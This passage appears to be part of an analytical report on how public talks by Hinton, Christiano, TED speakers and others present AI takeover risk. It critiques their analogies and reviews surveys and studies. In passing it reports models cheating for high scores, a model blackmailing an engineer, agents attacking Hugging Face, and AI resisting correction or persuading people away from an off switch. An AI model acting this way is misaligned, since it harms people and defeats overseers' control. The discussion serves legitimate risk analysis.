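Even the lower figure would justify substantial safety research, but it would not obviously justify halting a technology that might save more lives than it would be expected to take. The size of the estimate therefore matters much more for drastic measures. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10 per cent chance is enough for a halt. They point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

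Growiec and Prettner reach a similar conclusion with an economic model. In their main results, a planner acting on behalf of humanity would pay a great deal to prevent extinction, and might prefer not to build the AI if some of the risk remained. The planner may accept some risk if extra wealth can keep improving people's lives without limit, because the possible gains can then outweigh the chance of extinction, but would still pay a large amount to reduce it.

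This kind of reasoning can justify too much, because anybody can invent a disaster, give it a one in a million chance and demand that governments spend a fortune on preventing it. A serious estimate differs from an invented one in the quality of the arguments and evidence behind it. A p(doom) is best understood as a summary of how convincing someone finds those arguments, not as further evidence for them.

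Forecasters can at least test their judgement on questions that will soon be answered. In the 2026 survey, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this as such a restriction, because Anthropic had already released the models. A good record on such questions would be a reason to take a forecaster seriously, though a weaker one for unprecedented events.

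## How public talks present the danger

Many people first hear the argument that superintelligence is dangerous in a talk, where the speaker has an hour at most and can't assume any background knowledge. Speakers therefore rely on comparisons, such as a tiger cub or a king whose touch turns things to gold. A good comparison makes one premise easy to understand, but it can also lead listeners to accept another premise that the speaker has given no reason to believe.

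Hinton is probably the best known of these speakers. He left Google in 2023 to talk more freely about the risks of AI. Queen's University's *Living with Alien Beings* (2026) announced a lecture he gave in Ontario in January 2026, and MIT IMES's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2026) describes one in May with standing room only.

### The order of Hinton's lectures

Before turning to the danger, Hinton explained how language models handle meaning, according to Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), an online summary of the January lecture. He compared words to Lego blocks that can change shape. He thinks that people and language models both understand a sentence by adjusting the blocks until they all fit together. In a lecture in Hobart earlier that month, which Stellar Moments also summarises, his example was "She scrummed him with the frying pan." People can guess roughly what she did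 even though they have never seen the verb before.

Hinton uses this long introduction to argue against the "crazy idea" that language models are stochastic parrots, which string words together without understanding them, before he discusses a takeover. In his abstract for the May lecture, published in MIT IMES's *Judith Richter Lecture*, he promised to speculate about why the public is not more scared, and he gives this idea as one reason.

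He then argues that digital minds may be better than biological ones. Thousands of copies of a network can each study different data and pool what they learn by averaging the changes to their weights. In the interview transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he said that a sentence conveys about 100 bits, while copies with a trillion weights can share trillions of bits. The stated advantage was a factor of millions in the abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* and billions in January. Much of the difference comes from network size, since a billion bits is ten million times as much as 100 bits and a trillion is ten billion times as much.

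These ratios measure how much data moves, which is a poor guide to how much anyone learns. The words "the bridge is closed" can change a driver's whole route, while most of a trillion small adjustments may matter very little. Direct copying is still an advantage that people lack, which gives the first premise some support.

Next, Hinton explains why a capable agent would want power. Someone travelling from Switzerland to North America has the subgoal of getting to an airport. Hinton argues that an agent that can set itself subgoals will soon notice that power helps with nearly all of them. He told his interviewer that more power would be helpful "other things being equal". Critics such as Thorstad accept this, but argue that other things are often not equal.

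The argument depends most on its third premise, which Hinton says the least about. *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he discussed it more fully at a conference in New York in May 2026. He said that competition between bands of chimps had made our ancestors loyal to their own group and nasty to others, and that competition between companies to build the smartest AI would probably not produce beings that are nice to us. This argument does at least address how developers make AI, but it is incomplete. A company also loses customers if its product turns on them, and Hinton did not explain why the pressure for intelligence would outweigh the pressure for good behaviour.

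The January lecture ended with five minutes on consciousness. Hinton imagined a chatbot with a camera and a robot arm that misses when it points at an object, because someone has put a prism in front of its lens. Once it learns about the prism, it says that it had the subjective experience of the object being elsewhere. Hinton thinks it would be using the words exactly as people do. In his abstract for MIT CSAIL's *Living with Alien Beings*, he claims that people can use such words successfully even if their theory of how the words work is false, and gives "horizontal" and "vertical" as examples. These words can mislead. If rods point in random directions, about 115 times as many lie within one degree of horizontal as within one degree of vertical, because there are many horizontal directions but only one vertical line.

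Hinton says AI is a new kind of being. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered that language models are interactive fiction, trained to predict the language of actual beings. Lichtenberg writes that much of the urgency would disappear if Hinton were wrong on this point. Lichtenberg is mistaken, because the argument that AI is dangerous does not require machines to be conscious. By ending on consciousness, Hinton may lead listeners to think they need to worry only if they accept his most disputed philosophical view.

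### The tiger cub and the three-year-old

Hinton compares present AI to a cute tiger cub. It is a pleasure to watch it play, but its owner had better think about what happens when it grows up. In Hobart he listed three options for the owner: get rid of the cub, keep it drugged, or find a way to make sure it never wants to kill anyone. He thinks that people will not get rid of AI because it is too useful in medicine and education, and that drugging a tiger is unreliable, which leaves the last option.

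The comparison illustrates the first premise, particularly the danger of predicting how a system will behave later from how it behaves while it is weak. It doesn't support the third, because everyone knows what an adult tiger is like. Hinton distinguishes tigers from lions, which are social and might spare a person they had bonded with. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about a future AI, and the dispute is about whether it will resemble a tiger, a lion or a large dog.

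The comparison to a cub also makes AI's growth seem natural and leaves out the companies whose decisions produce it. A cub grows up by itself as long as someone feeds it, but a company has to decide to train each more powerful AI model, pay for it and release it, and it could stop at any of these points.

Hinton told the Hobart audience that the gap in ability between people and a superintelligence would be like the one between a three-year-old and an adult, or bigger. An adult who wanted control of a nursery would not need force. Boran (2026), in *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, recalls Hinton's suggestion that AI could manage people with the equivalent of sweets. Hinton uses this point to explain why an off switch would not be enough, since the machine could persuade the person beside the switch not to use it. In January, his example was the 2021 attack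 on the US Capitol, which showed that someone can get a building invaded by talking.

The comparison to adults and three-year-olds is a good answer to the idea that a machine without hands is harmless. But most adults who look after three-year-olds use their power to keep them safe, so the comparison isn't evidence about a machine's motives. People also train these machines and may be able to read a record of their thoughts, which three-year-olds can't do with adults. A person at an off switch might also have a second AI to warn them about the first one's tricks, if they had good reason to trust it.

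### The mother and the baby

Hinton's hope comes from the same picture. He says a baby is the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. This control evolved because a baby's crying is hard for its mother to bear and because hormones reward her for caring for it. He thinks developers should similarly build AI that cares more about people than about itself. In December 2025, he told Zhao (2025) that he had held this idea for only a few months.

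He contrasts an AI mother with the plan he attributes to the heads of technology companies, who picture themselves giving orders to a superintelligent assistant. He argues that such an assistant would soon realise that everything ran better without them. An AI mother would not want to be rid of her children, and he expects that most such mothers would also refuse to have the instinct removed, "because they don't want us to die" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). The same reasoning would lead a paperclip maximiser to keep its goal of making paperclips, but here it would protect people.

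The comparison with mothers shows that a very capable being can be devoted to a weak one, but it doesn't explain how anyone would produce that devotion in an AI. Evolution took millions of years and countless failures to produce it in mothers, and some still neglect their children. Hinton says good AIs would have to police the ones that turned out bad, because people could not. On how to produce the devotion, BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* quotes him describing his proposal as "the best I can do here, so far".

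Boran calls the image sexist, because it treats care as feminine and self-sacrifice as natural for women, and adds that maternal instinct is itself a doubtful idea. This is a fair criticism of the wording, but Hinton's argument would be just as strong if he said "parent", so it does not settle whether the plan could work. Boran also reports the philosopher Paul Thagard's objection that maternal care depends on chemistry and physiology that computers lack, so a machine could at best simulate it. A simulation that worked in every situation would be enough to keep people alive. Thagard's better point is that nobody can be sure it would still work once the machine's incentives changed.

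The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, a longtime friend of Hinton's, objects for a different reason. She wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency. A baby gets its mother to feed it, but she decides where it lives, what it may touch and when it sleeps. She also raises it to take over its own life, whereas people under Hinton's plan would remain babies forever. According to one of his slides, an AI mother would want people to realise their "full but rather limited potential". If the plan succeeded, humanity would be comfortable but disempowered. Hinton appears to accept this because he expects the alternatives to be worse.

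### Christiano's lectures

The Hinton Lectures are an annual series in Toronto, which Hinton co-founded in 2024 with the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian non-profit. AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ Return* (2025) gives their aim as demystifying AI for the public. Paul Christiano gave the November 2026 lectures. He had joined the OpenAI Foundation's board two months earlier but spoke for himself. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer.

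Christiano spent the first of his three evenings on why AI might try to take over, the second on why it might succeed, and the third on what to do. 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) reproduces the opening, in which he says that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He explains that in a takeover, AI systems would be pursuing goals and deciding what happens on Earth, and a person who tried to stop them, even the US president, would be as ineffective as someone trying to stop the US military alone.

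Christiano relies far less on animals than Hinton does. He argues that present training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that punishing the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. His main evidence is the attack on Hugging Face. He thinks it followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except mainly that the agents did not see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. These are large exceptions, since the fourth premise is supposed to establish that agents would have both traits. He responds that the agents had already learned to get past whatever stood between them and a good score. Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026) quotes him as saying that future agents "may end up treating humans as another obstacle".

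The second lecture was about the speed of AI progress. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that he cited a test built from freelance jobs of about ten hours each, in which AI agents now did about 40 per cent of the jobs acceptably, up from less than 2 per cent a year earlier. He also said that AI had brought more progress in mathematics in October than in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if AI research went the same way. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he qualified the comparison, saying that machine learning is messier than mathematics and held back more by shortages of computing power, though it also attracts far more money and attention.

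Christiano says AI could become "a second species" that outnumbers and outsmarts humans. The image makes the first premise vivid, and he supports it with figures. But the comparison suggests more independence than AI systems have so far. A species feeds itself and reproduces without permission, while a language model runs on computers that somebody pays for. He would reply that switching the systems off could be very hard once rival companies and countries depended on them, especially if the systems worked to stop people from agreeing to do so.

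Christiano's most alarming claim was that an AI accident is the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. Cancer causes about a quarter of all deaths in Canada, so the claim implies a chance of at least roughly 25 per cent. Infobae notes that in September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control within three years at 15 per cent. The two statements are consistent if much of the danger comes later, as he says it does, or if he has become more worried since. Listeners could not tell which from the claim alone. He did say plainly that he has no model that would produce a figure and that any number is a subjective opinion.

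### Five TED talks

TED talks are short, usually under twenty minutes, and the best-known ones on this subject each concentrate on part of the argument.

| Speaker | Main comparison | Premise it mostly concerns | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2015 | King Midas | Training gives the machine the wrong goal | AI that learns what people value |
| Sam Harris, 2016 | Ants; a message from aliens | Machines outmatch people, who suffer as a side effect | A large research effort on safety |
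| Russell, 2017 | Gorillas; King Midas | Machines outmatch people and have the wrong goal | Machines that are unsure what people want |
| Yudkowsky, 2023 | A chess program | People lose | An enforced worldwide ban on large training runs |
| Yoshua Bengio, 2025 | Driving into fog | None in particular | AI that predicts and explains but does not act |

Harris, a writer and neuroscientist, said that people do not hate ants but destroy them without a second thought when they want to put up a building. The physicist Stephen Hawking had made the same comparison in 2015, using the example of an anthill in a valley to be flooded for a hydroelectric dam. The comparison is a good illustration of the fifth premise, that a superintelligence could kill people without malice. But it assumes that the machine would care about us as little as engineers care about ants, even though the machine would have learned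 to think from human writing and engineers have no such connection to ants.

The anthill analogy also proves less than it seems to. Humans are much cleverer than ants and indifferent to them, yet have not come close to wiping them out. About 20 quadrillion ants are alive today. Defenders can reasonably answer that people have never wanted all the land, whereas a superintelligence with open-ended goals might. But that answer depends on the kind of goal the machine has, which the analogy does not address.

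Russell's comparison with gorillas illustrates the first premise. Their ancestors gave rise to ours, and gorillas now survive only where people let them. Since they are alive but have no say, the comparison illustrates disempowerment better than extinction. It fails at one important point, because gorillas never had a choice about what humans would want. People do have some influence over the goals of AI systems, and the danger depends on how much.

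Bostrom and Russell both use the story of King Midas to explain how a goal can go wrong even when a machine does exactly what it was told. Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and then could not eat. Bostrom's modern version is an AI told to make people smile. A weak AI tells jokes, but a superintelligent one attaches electrodes to their faces. The Midas story fits programs that maximise a simple formula better than it fits language models, which usually understand what a person means.

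Midas starves in Russell's telling, but in the Roman poet Ovid's version he admits his mistake, and the god who granted the wish lets him wash it off in a river. The endings differ only in whether Midas can take the wish back, so the myth illustrates a catastrophe only when combined with the fourth premise, that a machine would resist correction.

Russell's remedy is to build machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences but which are uncertain what those preferences are. Suppose a robot gives its plan a 70 per cent chance of being worth 1 to its owner and a 30 per cent chance of being worth −1. Going ahead is worth 0.4 on average. If the robot instead leaves the decision to an owner who can tell the difference, the plan goes ahead only if it is good, and the average rises to 0.7. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone. If the owner judges wrongly with probability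 *e*, the value of leaving the decision to the owner falls to 0.7 − *e*, and once *e* is above 0.3 the robot does better by ignoring the owner. The scheme becomes less safe as the machine grows more confident in its plans or less confident in its owner's judgement. Developers would also have to instil the aim of satisfying human preferences in the first place.

Harris borrowed his other analogy from Russell. If aliens sent word that they would land in fifty years, people would not tell each other to relax because fifty years is a long time. The analogy conveys urgency but does not illustrate any of the premises. It is aimed at people who accept that superintelligence is coming but avoid thinking about it, and it works only if they already think the visitors may be dangerous. It also has the same flaw as the tiger cub, to a greater degree, because aliens would arrive fully formed and people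 would have had no part in making them, whereas AI companies are building the machines and could build them differently or later.

Yudkowsky said that he could not predict how people would lose to a superintelligence, just as he could not predict the moves a top chess program would use to beat him. He is right that one can foresee a result without foreseeing the moves. But chess players start with equal pieces and opposite aims, and applying the analogy to a superintelligence would require a separate argument for each of those conditions. Bengio compared developing AI to driving through fog on a road that may lead to a cliff. His analogy is about how to act when nobody can see the road, and it adds no evidence that there is a cliff, so even a listener who thinks the risk is quite low can accept it.

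Sceptics use comparisons too. In the 2016 talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words), the programmer Maciej Cegłowski recalled that physicists at Los Alamos worked out whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. They could trust the answer because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well, and nobody understands intelligence in that way. He also asked his audience to imagine Einstein trying to get an unwilling cat into a carrier. The example is a good reminder that intelligence does not automatically bring control, although people do get most cats to the vet by using boxes, treats and patience.

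### What the word "alien" hides

The historian Yuval Noah Harari suggests that AI should stand for "alien intelligence", because these systems make decisions and produce ideas differently from humans. According to Constantin, Hinton similarly told *The Guardian* in October 2026 that people are creating "alien beings". The word "alien" suits the feared goals, which would give human welfare little or no weight.

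The idea that superintelligent machines would not be human-like fits badly with much of what Hinton says elsewhere in the same talks. He holds that language models understand sentences in much the same way as people do. He also traces the danger to what people have written. He said in 2025 that a model had learned to blackmail an engineer "by absorbing a lot of text from the internet". In 2023, as TRT World reported, he expected AI to learn manipulation from every novel ever written and from Machiavelli. To argue that developers should choose training material more carefully, he asks whether anyone would teach a child to read from the diaries of serial killers.

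In *Robert Wright on How AI Thinks and Why It Should Worry Us*, an interview with Mounk, the journalist Robert Wright goes further and argues that these machines are a lot like the human mind. He thinks they perform its core functions, even though nobody understood those functions well enough to build them in by hand. People can stop calling AI "alien" and still worry about it, as Wright does.

Calling these systems "alien" affects what listeners think can be done about them. People who picture visitors from space will think about defence, while people who know that companies train these systems on human writing, and then reward them for results, can question the choice of writing and results. The word also leads people to expect bizarre behaviour as the warning sign, but most of the misconduct that researchers have recorded so far is familiar from humans, such as cheating and lying to protect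 a project.

### What podcast guests disagree about

Listeners who hear several experts may conclude that the two sides have different values. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tested this on the podcast of Lex Fridman, a computer scientist whose interviews often last two or three hours. They used 491 of the 493 episodes from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models separately summarised what each guest said about the effects of AI and broke it into conclusions and premises, and a third model compared the results and produced the final version. The models labelled each premise as a present or past fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value. They also added premises that speakers had left unstated, which about three quarters of the conclusions needed.

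Of the 1,943 conclusions the researchers found, 209 concerned existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The researchers paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, leaving out the 40 pairs in which both came from the same person. In 82 per cent of the resulting 9,182 pairs, nobody could consistently hold both conclusions. The figure was 37 per cent for conclusions about jobs and 26 per cent for those about human relationships.

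For each conflicting pair, the models looked for root disagreements, the ones that would remain if the speakers agreed on everything else. The table compares how often each kind of premise appeared in the arguments with how often it was at the root of a disagreement about existential risk. Definitions make up the small remainder.

| Kind of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
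|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present or past facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

About two thirds of the root disagreements are about causes or forecasts, and about a ninth are about values. LeCun and Yampolskiy are a typical pair. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and thinks each person's AI assistant will block hostile persuasion as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy thinks permanent control would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of bugs for a century or more, and that nobody gets a second chance after extinction.

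Among the pessimists, a leading explanation of the danger, given in 14 chains of reasoning from 12 speakers, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. In another 11 chains, speakers said that technology would outpace human oversight. The optimists' most common reply, in 10 chains from 10 speakers, was that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. In six chains, speakers argued that AI lacks the drives that would make it dangerous because it comes from human design rather than evolution, which directly answers the tiger cub comparison.

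The study covers only the guests Fridman chose for one podcast. Its method also relies on language models, which may miss values the speakers left unstated. Koçak and colleagues had two doctoral students check 200 of the extracted chains, and the students accepted 196 without reservation. The Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration between worried and sceptical forecasters also found that the two groups differed mainly about causes and forecasts. The optimists' reply about the near term has probably held up worst, since the recordings stop in March 2026, before much of that year's progress.

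If the finding is right, many of the stock comparisons don't address what the experts disagree about. The anthill and the alien fleet make people feel how bad it would be to be at the mercy of something stronger, which hardly anyone on the other side denies. The experts disagree about whether training would produce such a machine and whether people could correct it in time. Christiano's account of how models learn to cheat addresses that dispute, whether or not it is correct.

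### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

LeCun objects that these talks describe machines that do not exist. Nicholas Thompson, who interviewed Hinton in 2025, had spoken to LeCun the day before and summarised his view that current language models are useful tools which lack a model of the world and cannot plan, and that people would have to design bad intentions into them. Hinton answered that the models were improving in all these respects. Later events support Hinton on planning, since OpenAI's agents carried out a long and well-organised attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI did not intend that attack, which is also evidence against the idea that harmful conduct requires a designer who intends harm.

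Other critics think the warnings do harm even if they are sincere. In May 2023 Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, said that Hinton was skipping over discrimination, hate speech and non-consensual pornography to worry about something further off. She was also upset that he had not spoken up when Google forced out her colleague Timnit Gebru, who had studied the harms of language models. Another critic, Aidan Gomez, co-wrote the paper behind today's language models and runs Cohere, an AI company Hinton had invested in. Gomez thought talk of AI launching nuclear weapons was harmful to practical policy.

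In a 2025 paper in *PNAS*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether fear of extinction crowds out other concerns about AI. In three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, they showed some participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, and others headlines about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. In every group, people remained more concerned about present harms, such as bias and misinformation. Experiments can't settle Mitchell's complaint about Hinton's silence, which is about his record.

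This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction claim, but it covers only brief reading and what people say straight afterwards. Parliaments have limited time and foundations have limited budgets, so their attention could still shift even if no individual voter worried less about bias. Headlines also have less force than an hour-long talk by a Nobel laureate, and the people who attend such a talk may be unusual, as the worried audience at Harvard was.

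Infobae also cites a remark by the technology site Gizmodo that some safety organisations raise funds and that urgency helps them do so, though Gizmodo thought it cynical to explain their warnings by money alone. Companies that sell AI have a far larger financial interest in the public staying calm.

### What speakers ask audiences to support

Hinton mostly asks people to put pressure on governments. He wants an international network of institutes to study how to keep AI from wanting to take over. He thinks rival states would share the results, because neither China's leaders nor President Trump wants to lose control to a machine. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to prevent nuclear war even though they loathed each other. He estimates that about 1 per cent of AI research goes into safety and would like the share to be closer to half.

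The plan depends on countries being able to share what makes AI safe without sharing what makes it powerful, and Hinton believes that the two are largely separate. A technique Christiano invented is evidence against this. He and his colleagues intended feedback from human raters to make AI follow people's wishes, but it also made chatbots good enough to sell. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* reports Hinton's own remark that it gave OpenAI a huge advantage over Google. Christiano now expects the technique to break down at some point as systems become more capable.

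Hinton has also called for a ban on developing superintelligence, and in October 2026 he joined 400 scientists who want a global body to contain AI. Yet he tells audiences that more powerful AI is inevitable because it is so useful. Someone can hold both views by supporting a ban while preparing for it to fail, but a listener might reasonably ask which outcome he expects. In November 2026 he was due to describe his worries to the 27 leaders of the European Union at a summit in Dublin, and he said beforehand that Christiano's short timescales had frightened even him.

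Christiano thinks people should probably slow AI development now and use the time to build the security and rules that would let them stop later. His third lecture covered openness about what companies are doing, shared safety standards and agreements between countries. A few days later, in an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he said that companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he said, China could steal a superintelligence while it was still improving, and the company that built it could no longer slow down even if it saw its models going wrong.

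Yudkowsky, who asks for the most, called in a 2023 talk for an international ban on large training runs that governments would be willing to enforce by destroying a rogue data centre, even at the risk of war. That policy makes sense only to someone who finds nearly every premise convincing, whereas Hinton's institutes would be worth their modest cost even to someone who thinks the danger is small. Rob Wiblin, who introduced Christiano's lectures for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, urged persuaded listeners to look for full-time jobs working on the problem, and the rest to speak about it publicly and frankly.
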